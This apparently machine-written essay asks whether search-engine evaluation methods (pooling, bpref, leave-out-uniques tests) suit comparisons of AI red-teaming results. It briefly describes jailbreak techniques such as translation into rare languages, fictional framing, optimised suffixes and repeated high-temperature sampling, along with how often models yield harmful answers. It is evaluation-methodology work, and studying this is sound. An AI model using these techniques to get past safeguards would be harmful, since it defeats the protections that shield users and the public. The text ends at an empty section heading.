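# Comparing AI safety evaluations with pooled, incomplete human judgments: does bpref's robustness carry over to red-team results?

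## How search engines are tested with partial judgments, and why safety testers face a similar problem

Information retrieval is the field of computer science that studies search engines. Since the 1960s, its researchers have compared search engines by giving them the same questions and documents and checking how near the top each one ranks the useful documents. People have to judge which documents are useful, but a collection of realistic size is too large to read in full. Researchers usually handle this with pooling, in which people read only the documents that at least one of the competing systems ranked highly, and researchers compute scores from those partial judgments.

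People who test the safety of AI models face a similar problem. They look for rare harmful outputs among far more text than anyone can read, and they want to know which model is safer or which way of searching for failures works best. It is therefore tempting to borrow the method used to test search engines, along with bpref, a score that two information retrieval researchers published in 2004 for collections in which most judgments are missing.

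### Test collections and pooling

The basic tool for testing a search engine is the test collection, which consists of a set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what somebody wants to find out), and relevance judgments, which record the documents a search engine should return for each topic. *TREC: Continuing Information Retrieval's Tradition of Experimentation* (Voorhees, 2007) traces the design to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, whose group built a collection of 1,400 documents and 225 requests. That makes 315,000 pairs of document and request, a large but manageable number to judge. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that in the first test collections, people judged every document for every topic.

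Judging every document for every topic soon becomes impossible. TREC-8, built by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1999, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, which makes about 26 million pairs. At thirty seconds a pair, one person working full time would need more than a century to judge them all.

Judging a random sample does not help either. Voorhees points out that relevant documents make up such a small share of a collection that a sample of reasonable size would contain almost none. In TREC-8, the average topic has about 95 known relevant documents, and NIST's judges read about 1,737 documents per topic. If NIST had drawn those 1,737 at random, the sample for a topic with 95 relevant documents would have contained none of them about 73% of the time.

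Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in a 1975 report on what an "ideal" test collection would look like. Large-scale pooling began in 1992 with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly workshop that NIST started after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency asked it for a large test collection. The organisers send the documents and topics to research groups. Each group runs its search engine and returns a run, which is a ranked list of documents for each topic. For each topic, the organisers combine the top *k* documents from every run into a pool, without duplicates. Human judges label each document in the pool relevant or non-relevant, without knowing which system retrieved it. Every document outside the pool counts as non-relevant.

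For TREC-8, 41 groups submitted 129 runs, and NIST pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of them (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022, *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*). Search engines tend to retrieve many of the same documents, so the pools ranged from 1,046 to 2,992 documents per topic, compared with 7,100 if no two runs had overlapped. Assessors made 86,830 judgments, covering a third of one percent of the 26 million topic-document pairs.

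### Average precision and Kendall's tau

The rule that everything outside the pool counts as non-relevant rests on the completeness assumption: that the judges have, near enough, found every relevant document. To see what happens when they have not, it helps to have the usual score at hand. Average precision rewards a run for placing relevant documents early. For each relevant document, take the share of relevant documents among all those at or above its rank. A relevant document that the run never retrieved contributes zero. The average of these values over all *R* relevant documents is the score:

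AP = (1/*R*) × Σ (relevant documents at or above rank *r*) / *r*

where the sum runs over the ranks *r* at which the run has a relevant document. Researchers then average over topics, which gives mean average precision, or MAP.

In a small example, three runs each return five documents for one topic, and testers pool the top three from each run. The pool contains d1, d2, d3, d6 and d8, and the judges find d1 and d3 relevant. Run A has them at ranks 1 and 3, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Run C has d1 at rank 3 and never retrieves d3, so its average precision is (1/3 + 0) / 2 = 0.17.

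| Run | Documents in rank order | AP from the pool's judgments | AP if d9 is relevant too | AP if d4 and d9 are relevant too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | d1, d2, d3, d4, d5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| B | d2, d1, d6, d3, d7 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| C | d8, d2, d1, d9, d4 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Nobody judged d4 or d9. If d9 is relevant, all three scores were wrong, but the ranking is still A, B, C, which is enough for anyone who only wanted to know which system is best. If d4 is relevant as well, B and C change places. In that case, B ranked above C only because the pool stopped too early to include two of C's relevant documents.

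Kendall's tau puts a number on how far two such orderings agree. Count the smallest number *s* of swaps between neighbours that turns one ordering into the other. With *n* runs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is also the largest number of swaps anyone could need, and

τ = 1 − 2*s* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Identical orderings give a tau of 1, exactly opposite ones give −1, and two random orderings give 0 on average. In the table, the pool's judgments give the order A, B, C and the last column gives A, C, B. One of the three pairs is swapped, so τ = 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. With three runs, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so it is more informative with dozens of runs. *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) uses a rule of thumb from earlier work, by which orderings with a tau above 0.9 are equivalent for practical purposes and those with a tau below 0.8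 are noticeably different.

### Why the completeness assumption was good enough

The completeness assumption was not literally true of the early TREC collections. Buckley and colleagues report that the information retrieval researcher Justin Zobel examined three of them in 1998 and found that pooling had missed many relevant documents, especially for topics that already had many. The method was still useful because researchers mostly used it to rank systems, and the missing documents did not come mainly from any one system. According to a NIST summary slide, they were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics.

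Zobel also tested whether a collection can be reused to score a new system that did not contribute to the pool. For each run, Zobel removed the relevant documents that only that run had added to the pool, then recomputed the run's score. The average change was 0.5% for the TREC-5 collection and 2.2% for TREC-3. Replacing one human judge with another can change scores by about as much, so researchers treated differences of this size as noise.

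More than twenty years later, Voorhees and colleagues ran a stronger test by adding five new runs to TREC-8, three of them from neural search models of a kind that did not exist in 1999. These models match meanings as well as words, so they might retrieve relevant documents that no older system had ranked highly. The researchers pooled the new runs with 52 old ones that NIST had left out of the original pools, this time to a depth of 50, and had people judge the 3,842 documents that nobody had judged before. Only 158 were relevant, which adds about 3% to the known relevant documents. The judges found no new relevant documents for 18 of the 50 topics.

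With the larger set of judgments, nearly every score fell a little. The best run's score went from 0.4692 to 0.4587. But the ordering of all 134 runs by MAP hardly changed. Tau between the old and new orderings was 0.9933, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed places. The harmless column of the table above shows the same effect on a small scale.

The result has limits because nobody read the remaining half a million documents, so relevant ones that none of these systems ranked highly would still be missing. TREC-8 was also an unusually good collection, with deep pools, a large judging budget, and 13 runs in which people refined the searches by hand and found many relevant documents that the automatic systems had missed. A fixed budget covers a smaller share of a collection as it grows, and Buckley and colleagues found that pools too small for their collection can favour some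 systems over others. Buckley and Voorhees had designed bpref for this setting, using only the order of the judged documents and ignoring the unjudged ones.

### Red teaming and rare unsafe outputs

Safety testers mostly find failures by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was using "red team" for the people who modelled the Soviet side. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition is broad, and when Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, most of them by AI companies, they found no agreement on what to test, who should do it or how much to disclose. Some companies hired subject experts,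 some paid crowdworkers, and some had language models write the attacks.

The target model is the AI model under test. A red-team method is a person, team or program that searches for inputs that make the target model fail. An unsafe output is one that breaks the evaluation's written safety criteria, and it corresponds to a relevant document in a search test. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counted as producing an unsafe output. If one method succeeds in 65 of 100 attempts and another in 40 of 100, their attack success rates are 0.65 and 0.40.

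Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge in that definition can be a human or a program. Programs range from simple text matching to a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. Either kind of judge is a proxy for the safety criteria and can get them wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them, for reasons that go well beyond the choice of judge.

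The unsafe rate is the share of a target model's outputs that are unsafe under a stated distribution of inputs. It differs from the attack success rate, which depends on the attacks. The unsafe rate can be very low, even for requests that clearly violate the model's usage policy. Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to single requests of this kind 98.76% of the time in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*.

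Testers who look at only one answer per question, though, can easily mistake a low rate of harmful answers for a rate of zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took a single answer to each request, always choosing the model's most probable next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had an automated judge score them. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single-answer test, and at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of them in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

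The ranking of the models also changed as the number of samples grew. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed, and at 10,000 Llama had given harmful answers to 74.0% of requests. A tester who took only a few samples could therefore have picked the wrong model as the safer one.

Angell and colleagues could do this only because a program did the judging. Their experiment produced more than three million answers per model, about 36 times the number of judgments that NIST collected for the whole of TREC-8. With people as judges, the budget is more likely to be a few hundred or a few thousand outputs. Suppose that a target model's unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000 and that people judge 500 outputs drawn at random. The chance that not one of them is unsafe is

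(1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of the time, then, the judges would read 500 outputs and find none that were unsafe. A second model with twice the unsafe rate would also have none in about 37% of such samples. In about 22% of comparisons, both models would have no unsafe outputs in their samples and so look equally safe.

A larger sample helps, but the number of samples needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) note in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. At a rate of about 1 in 100,000, they say, direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs.

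The same arithmetic ruled out random samples for TREC. The builders of search collections got around it by using the search engines to select which documents people would read. Safety testers could do the same by merging the outputs that several red-team methods or classifiers rate as most likely to be unsafe, then having people judge the merged set. Most outputs would remain unjudged by people, even if a classifier had labelled them. Counting them all as safe would repeat the completeness assumption without the decades of TREC experiments behind it. Leaving them out, as bpref does, seems more careful, but bpref was designed for missing search judgments. Can it rank safety results correctly when most outputs are unjudged and some of those are unsafe?

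## Choosing what is pooled, what is ranked and what is compared

Whether bpref can rank safety results depends first on whether testers want to compare detectors, red-team methods or target models. Detectors are classifiers or reviewers that order existing outputs from most to least likely unsafe. Only detectors work on a fixed collection, as search engines do. Red-team methods and target models create new text for people to judge, which limits how widely testers can reuse each human label.

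### Comparing detectors on one set of transcripts

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 conversations with its model and wants to know which of several detectors is best at ranking the unsafe ones highest. This is close to an ordinary search test. The topic is a harm category, such as help with fraud. Each document is a transcript, and each run is one detector's ranking of all 10,000. A transcript is relevant if it contains an unsafe output in that category.

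Because every detector ranks the same transcripts, each human label can be used to score all of them. If a reviewer labels a transcript because one detector ranked it in its top 100, that label also counts in the scores of detectors that ranked it 900th or 7,000th. The same labels can be used to score detectors built later. With three detectors and a pool depth of 100, reviewers read at most 300 transcripts per category, and fewer if the detectors' top 100s overlap.

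Testers already do something similar. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading a sample when a dataset is too large to read in full, chosen either at random or by signs of trouble such as error messages. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compares several scanners, which use a language model to look for flaws in transcripts of AI agents at work. People graded a stratified random sample of the transcripts, and the researchers reweighted the results to correct for the sampling. Most scanners' results broadly matched the human grades, but one scanner that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for tool failures barely distinguished bad transcripts from good ones.

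Those researchers measured agreement on grades, but bpref requires a ranking. A detector that gives each transcript one of a few grades leaves thousands of ties, so testers should use a finer score, such as a probability, or fix a rule for breaking ties. A high bpref would then mean that the detector ranks this set well, but it would not show how many unsafe conversations the set contains.

### Comparing red-team methods against one target model

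Red-team methods are harder to fit into the scheme. The topic can still be a harm category, or a single forbidden behaviour that all the methods try to elicit from the same target model. The document is a finding, which is an attack together with the output it produced. A method's run is its list of findings, and a finding is relevant if the output is unsafe.

The list must be ordered, but a red-team method may not rank its findings. Testers can require each method to score every finding by how likely it estimates the output is to be unsafe, before any human judge sees it. Ordering findings by time of discovery would reward speed instead. All the methods also need the same number of attempts, because a method with 10,000 attempts can choose its top 30 from far more successes than a method with 100.

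Findings also overlap much less than search results do. Two search engines that retrieve the same document return the same identifier, but two red-team methods rarely write the same text. This problem arose at TREC in 1999, when it began testing systems that answered questions with short strings of text. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, concluded that a reusable collection is fundamentally harder to create for this task because answers, unlike documents, don't have identifiers.

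NIST's judges labelled 37,927 answers that year, and *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* counts 35,684 unique strings among them, or 94%. In the TREC-8 document pools, only about 24% of the results were distinct. If red-team findings overlap as little as the NIST answers did, pooling saves the judges almost no work, and most labels help to score only the method that produced the finding.

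### Merging near-duplicate findings

Like average precision, bpref gives no credit for a relevant item that is missing from a run. If two red-team methods have no findings in common, neither can score higher than its share of all the unsafe findings in the pool. The score therefore depends heavily on how testers count findings, especially on when they treat two attacks as the same.

Suppose methods X and Y each submit 30 findings. All of X's are unsafe, as are ten of Y's, which Y ranks first. The reviewers then notice that X's 30 findings are rewordings of three attacks.

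| Counting rule | Unsafe findings from X | Unsafe findings from Y | bpref of X | bpref of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every finding counts | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rewordings count once | 3 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Which method wins depends only on the merging rule. Search researchers have had the same problem with near-duplicate web pages. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues, 2021) describes Bernstein and Zobel's definition, which counts two pages as near-duplicates if a user would get the same information from either one for every reasonable query. Under their novelty principle, a relevant page no longer counts as relevant if the user has already seen a near-duplicate higher in the ranking. Applying this principle to the runs in a 2004 TREC web test lowered mean average precision by 20% on average. In a later collection, 40 of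 the 47 relevant documents for one topic were near-duplicates of the same Wikipedia article.

Without a rule for merging duplicates, a search engine that removes them can get a lower score on the usual measures. Fröbe, Bittner and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Content-Equivalent Near-Duplicates on the Evaluation of Search Engines*, found that a system that filtered out duplicates could drop between 8 and 53 places in the worst case, depending on the test.

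Collections of attacks on AI systems are at least as repetitive. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) gathered 868,374 records of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text an AI system reads, and 48.8% were exact duplicates. Removing exact copies still leaves many variants. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines an online game in which players write prompt injections against one another's defences. It counted 271,378 distinct texts after ignoring capitalisation and spacing, but these fell into only 121,226 families of similar wording.

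Attacks can also be told apart by criteria other than wording. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counts two attacks as distinct only if they differ materially in how they work, which part of the system they target, or a few other respects, such as the access an attacker needs. By this rule, two attacks in the same file are distinct if one relies on the model following written instructions and the other on the computer running code. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) distinguishes three levels of duplication (identical files, identical text after light cleaning, and a shared structural template) but treats none of them as the definition of "same attack".

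Merging attacks by mechanism seems the better choice for comparing red-team methods, because a developer who fixes one weakness may stop every rewording that exploits it. But it requires a list of mechanisms, and that list can favour one of the methods being compared. *AutoPI* (2026) reports coverage, the share of listed techniques with which an attacker succeeded at least once, so thirty successes with one technique count once. The attack program under test builds its attacks from the same list, so the paper also reports measures of variety that do not use the list. It compares attackers at equal sample sizes because coverage grows with the number of successes.

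Testers who mainly care about variety may not need bpref. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) measures how often a method finds a given number of unique successful attacks within a fixed number of trials. This measure still requires a merging rule, but no ranking.

If testers use bpref, they should fix the merging rule before judging starts, apply it without knowing which method produced which finding, and report scores under both a strict and a loose rule. They should also judge the outputs before merging the attacks. Near-duplicate web pages can usually share a label, but a target model may refuse an attack on one attempt and comply with the same attack on the next.

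### Comparing target models

A buyer or a regulator is more likely to ask which model is safer. For that question, the topic can be a test prompt and the document a model's output, and "relevant" still means unsafe. But each model writes its own outputs, so testers can't apply a human label on one model's answer to another model's answer to the same prompt. They have to judge each model separately.

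A model does not normally rank its own outputs, so red-teaming has no natural run either. The testers could use a detector to order the outputs, but bpref would then measure how well the detector sorted each list.

Suppose models A and B each produce 10,000 outputs. A has 100 unsafe outputs (1%) and B has one (0.01%). If a detector ranks every unsafe output above every safe one in both lists, bpref and average precision are 1.0 for both models, even though A produces unsafe outputs 100 times as often.

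Now suppose the detector makes one mistake in each list by ranking a safe output first. Bpref penalizes this mistake less when a list has more unsafe outputs, so A's score falls to 0.99 and B's falls to 0. Anyone who took a high score as a sign of safety would pick the wrong model, because bpref measures how well the detector orders the outputs, not how often the model produces unsafe ones. Judging more outputs would not help, since the example already assumes a correct label for all 20,000.

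Published comparisons of target models accordingly use rates or counts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then as jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Across all the models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark's top grade requires a rate of 0.1% or less. If A's and B's outputs came from such a test, B would earn that grade, while A's rate would be ten times the limit.

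*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also used a shared set of attacks. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

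### When attack success rates can be compared

Rates have their own problems. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a reported attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They give two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim about safety or effectiveness. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those probabilities accurately.

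To pin down the probability, they ask testers to write a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- success criteria *s*, which determine whether a response to a given request is undesirable;
- a goal distribution *D*, from which the harmful requests come;
- conditions *C*, which cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

Just as the judge is a proxy for *s*, the list of test prompts in an actual experiment is only a stand-in for *D*.

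A published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat shows how coherence can fail. Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 0.89, while GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to the request, had 0.31. These rates measure different things, because Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG drew only one response. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98 chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

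Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repeated sampling contributes by itself. For each of the 100 harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct dataset, they drew 49 responses under each of 49 settings, without a jailbreak. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed around 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

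This happened because higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 0.20 for one try and still 0.20 for 49 tries. If each of the 100 requests succeeds 20% of the time instead, the rate is again 0.20 for one try but more than 0.999 for 49 tries (1 − 0.8^49).

Repeated sampling can therefore look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different set of 160 requests and asked Llama 2 7B Chat each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, which gave a rate of 0.83. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 0.88 for the best one, though with a different judge.

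Even when two rates are estimates of the same kind of probability, errors by the judge can distort the comparison. If α is the true success probability, the expected rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected rates are 0.46 and 0.60. That happens if TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 for one model and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other.

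When unsafe outputs are rare, a judge can obscure the difference between two models even if its error rates are the same for both. The automated judge that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. With those error rates, it would be expected to flag 3.0% of responses from model A in the earlier example and 2.3% from model B, although A's true rate of unsafe outputs is a hundred times B's.

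The requests may also be poor stand-ins for what they are meant to test. In the 160-request set, ten requests were meant to test for forbidden political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Later experiments support these criticisms. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. Translating the requests into less common languages had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when a program checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model judged the answers. In many cases the target model had only translated the request back into English.

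Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each got and how it used them. One attack rewrites the request and the other wraps it in a fictional story. The rewriting attack led by 64% to 32% before the change and trailed by 16% to 66% after it. They did not repeat the full runs, so chance may account for some of the gap. *The Great Pretender* (2026) identifies chance as a problem, reporting that an attack's success rate can drop sharply when success depends on ten evaluations instead of one.

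Maple and colleagues cite some of the measure's weaknesses but keep it because it is widely used, easy to interpret and suitable for comparison with earlier work. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single rate is "not wrong" but is incomplete without the spread of results across different versions of the attack.

The case for keeping the rate is strong within a single, controlled test. Maple and colleagues gave every model the same requests and applied the same judging procedure, which does much to establish conceptual coherence. Measurement validity is less certain, because their automated judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. Three of the five larger models appeared safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues could not tell whether this difference was real.

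Comparison with earlier work is the weakest of their reasons, since Maple and colleagues themselves could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. It therefore makes sense to keep using success rates to compare target models within one study, provided researchers give each model the same number of attempts and check the judge's errors on each, but not to rank models or attacks using success rates from different papers.

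Bpref would not get around these problems when testers compare red-team methods. A method with 392 tries per request still has an advantage over a method with one, and wrong labels still distort the scores. Even with careful testing, bpref suits only some of the comparisons:

| Comparison | What testers want to know | Does one label serve every contestant? | Does bpref fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors on one set of transcripts | Which detector ranks unsafe outputs highest | Yes | Yes |
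| Red-team methods against one target model | Which method finds more distinct unsafe outputs | Only where findings overlap | Only with a ranked list from each method, equal attempts and a fixed merging rule |
| Target models | How often each model is unsafe | No | No, testers need a rate |

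## Building a pool that does not favour one method

Bpref is suitable for comparing detectors and, under stricter conditions, red-team methods. In both cases, judges assess only what the contributors put into the pool. If most contributors look for the same kind of failure, the judges will mostly see that kind, and a method that finds other kinds may get no credit for them.

*Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees) calls a collection fair if it is not biased against any system that helped to build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not. Testers need a reusable collection if they want to score next year's detector with this year's labels.

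### The leave-out-uniques test

Researchers use the leave-out-uniques test to check whether a collection is reusable. They delete the relevant items that only one team contributed, as if that team had never taken part, then score every run again and see how much the scores and the ranking change.

NIST later left out whole teams instead of single runs, because a team's runs often retrieve nearly the same documents, so leaving out one run removes few documents from the pool. Even then, the average change in score was only 0.8% for TREC-8 and 1.1% for the TREC-9 web collection. Two cross-language collections with few participants had larger average changes, of 6.3% and 8.0%.

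Suppose teams A, B and C each submit a detector that ranks the same transcripts, and testers pool each detector's top three. The judges find four unsafe transcripts in the pool, t1 to t4, and two safe ones, s1 and s2. The table gives each detector's average precision over its top three.

| Detector | Top three | AP with all the judgments | AP without C's unique finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | t1, t2, s1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
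| B | t1, s2, t2 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| C | t3, t4, t1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Only C found t3 and t4. If C had become available a year later, nobody would have labelled those two transcripts, the testers would have counted them as safe, and C, the best detector, would have ranked last.

However, if there is a fifth unsafe transcript that none of the three detectors ranked highly, deleting one team's finds will not reveal it.

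### How the AQUAINT collection became biased

In 2005 NIST built a collection called AQUAINT from about 1.03 million news articles, reusing 50 topics that already had judgments from an older collection about half the size. Fifty runs each contributed their top 55 documents per topic to the pool. NIST expected the pool to be good because the runs were more varied than usual and simulations on older collections had suggested that a depth of 50 was enough.

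One of the runs, sab05ror1, came from Chris Buckley of Sabir Research. His system searched for the 250 terms that occurred most often in the documents judged relevant to the same topic in the older collection, whereas search engines usually start from the words of the topic.

The run's MAP on AQUAINT was 0.266, slightly above the median. But of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool, about 405 were relevant and had not been contributed by any other run. No run in the history of TREC's main collections had a higher share. Without those documents, its MAP would have been 0.202, which is 24% lower. The best run in the pool had the next-largest fall, at 12%, and every other run lost 8% or less.

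Buckley and colleagues traced the anomaly to the topic titles. They measured how often a topic's title words appeared in its relevant documents, on a scale where 1 means every document contains every title word. For the same 50 topics, the figure was 0.719 in AQUAINT and 0.588 in the older collection, and it was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of them. Across all the documents sab05ror1 retrieved, relevant or not, the figure was 0.388, compared with an average of 0.600 for the other runs.

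The likely cause was that documents containing the title words filled so many of the top 55 places in AQUAINT that other relevant documents never reached the judges. A sensible search engine ranks documents with the title words first, and their number roughly doubles when a collection doubles in size, so a depth that was adequate for half a million documents was too shallow for AQUAINT's million.

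NIST noticed the bias only because one team had done something unusual. For the still larger terabyte collections, built from about 25 million web documents, TREC required runs that used only the topic title as the query. The title-word figure for the 2005 collection was 0.898, yet leaving out each team's unique finds changed scores by only 3.9% on average, and MAP and bpref ranked the systems almost identically. Buckley and colleagues still believed the judgments were biased, because all the contributors shared the same preference. They admitted that their evidence was circumstantial, since no run had used a different method and found what the others missed.

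### Pool depth and the variety of contributors

With 300 labels per harm category, testers can label the top 100 items from each of three contributors or the top 25 from each of twelve. Any overlap between the lists would leave some labels unused.

The depth can vary between runs. For some of its queries, *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for searching across languages, took the top 25 documents from runs that the submitting teams had marked as baselines and the top 50 from the others. This reduces labelling for runs that are unlikely to add anything new, but gives the other runs more influence over the pool.

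A shallow pool drawn from similar contributors risks misranking other kinds of system. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues, 2020) pooled the top ten results from about half of the traditional, mostly word-matching runs in a 2019 TREC test. It used those judgments to rank the neural runs, then compared that ranking with the one produced by pooling results from all the runs. On a measure of the top ten results, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.68 for document search and 0.57 for passage search. Researchers consider two rankings noticeably different when tau is below 0.8. When half of the neural runs were pooled instead, tau for the remaining neural runs was 0.84 for document search and 0.87 for passage search.

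Some of that gap may come from the number of runs rather than their type. Each task had only 11 traditional runs, against 26 or 27 neural ones, so the traditional pools were smaller. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more runs with more variety might have produced a better pool.

The TREC-8 experiment described earlier, in which new neural runs hardly changed the ranking, seems to contradict this result. Voorhees and colleagues attribute the difference to TREC-8's better pools, which were much deeper and drew on many more runs. With pools like these, a new system would be misjudged only if it found many unknown relevant documents and ranked them above most of the known ones, on enough topics to matter. They think this unlikely but cannot rule it out. Their three neural runs were also weak, and two scored below an ordinary word-matching search.

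Averages over 50 topics can hide large errors on single topics. On one TREC-8 topic, a neural run rose 53 places after the new judgments, although its average precision increased only from 0.002 to 0.019. Safety testers often report results separately for each harm category, so such an error would be more visible in their work.

Voorhees and colleagues also tested how much TREC-8 depended on the manual runs, in which people refined the searches by hand. Of the 4,728 relevant documents in the original judgments, 1,131 had come only from manual runs. They deleted these documents and added pools from the neural runs and from automatic runs that NIST had not pooled in 1999. The new pools recovered fewer than 100 of the deleted documents. The ranking of the systems still stayed almost the same, with a tau of 0.98, partly because the manual runs were so good that they still ranked highest.

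A pool can therefore miss a fifth of the relevant items and still rank its systems correctly. That is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which detector is best, but not for a developer who wants to know what can go wrong. Missing items can also change the ranking. *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (2020) cites an experiment on the 2006 terabyte collection in which removing the documents that only the manual runs had found changed the order of the systems.

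### Fixed depth or adaptive selection

Fixed-depth pooling uses many labels on poor runs. Adaptive methods use the judgments made so far to choose the next item. In move-to-front pooling, all runs start with equal priority, and the judge reads the highest-ranked unjudged document from the run with the highest priority. If the document is relevant, the run gets the maximum priority; otherwise, the run's priority drops. Buckley and colleagues estimated that this would let NIST judge documents down to about rank 200 with the same effort as a depth-100 pool. They still thought that depth insufficient for very large collections.

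Bandit methods extend the idea by treating each run as a slot machine with an unknown payout, where finding a relevant document counts as a payout. They balance judging documents from the best run so far against trying other runs. In simulations on old collections, bandit methods matched pooling with far fewer judgments.

The first real attempt went less well. *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques* (Voorhees, 2018) describes a collection of about 1.8 million news articles that NIST built with 30,030 judgments on 50 topics. For 21 topics, more than a third of the judged documents were relevant, a sign that many more relevant documents remained unread. Only one team had found each of a large percentage of the known relevant documents, so leaving out a team could seriously damage the collection.

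One topic had 324 known relevant documents, and a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. In a test with about 300 judgments per topic, the bandit method kept selecting documents from that run, which supplied a third of the relevant documents in the judged set. Voorhees concludes that the aim of building a collection is to find an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than as many as possible.

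The same test compared the bandit method with a random sample of equal size that favoured the top ranks. When Voorhees scored runs on their top ten results, the bandit's judgments pushed one run down 11 places from its position under the full judgments, while the sample's judgments moved no run down by more than one. The bandit did better with average precision, where its largest drop was two places and the sample's was seven.

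A third approach trains a classifier on the judgments and sends the judge whichever unread document it rates most likely to be relevant. TREC used a classifier called HiCAL this way from 2019, starting from depth-10 pools. Because HiCAL can pick documents that no run retrieved, a team's "unique" documents are no longer well defined. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *TREC Deep Learning Track*, adapted the test by removing each team's unique finds from the starting pool and rerunning the selection ten times. Most runs kept their usual rank, and the others moved only a little.

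The same way of choosing documents failed on the much larger collection that TREC used in 2021. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too Many Relevants*, report that the judging budget ran out before the process had found an adequate sample of the relevant documents.

*Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) found that for collections with few relevant documents per topic, no method it tested gave reliably reusable judgments at sampling rates below 5%. Unsafe outputs are often rarer than relevant documents, so most safety evaluations probably resemble these collections.

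In red teaming, a developer who wants to fix as many failures as possible should judge more findings from the most productive method, as a bandit algorithm would. Testers who want to compare methods should avoid this, because a method that succeeds early would get more of its findings judged, and the kind of failure it finds would make up most of the pool.

### What red-team contributors have in common

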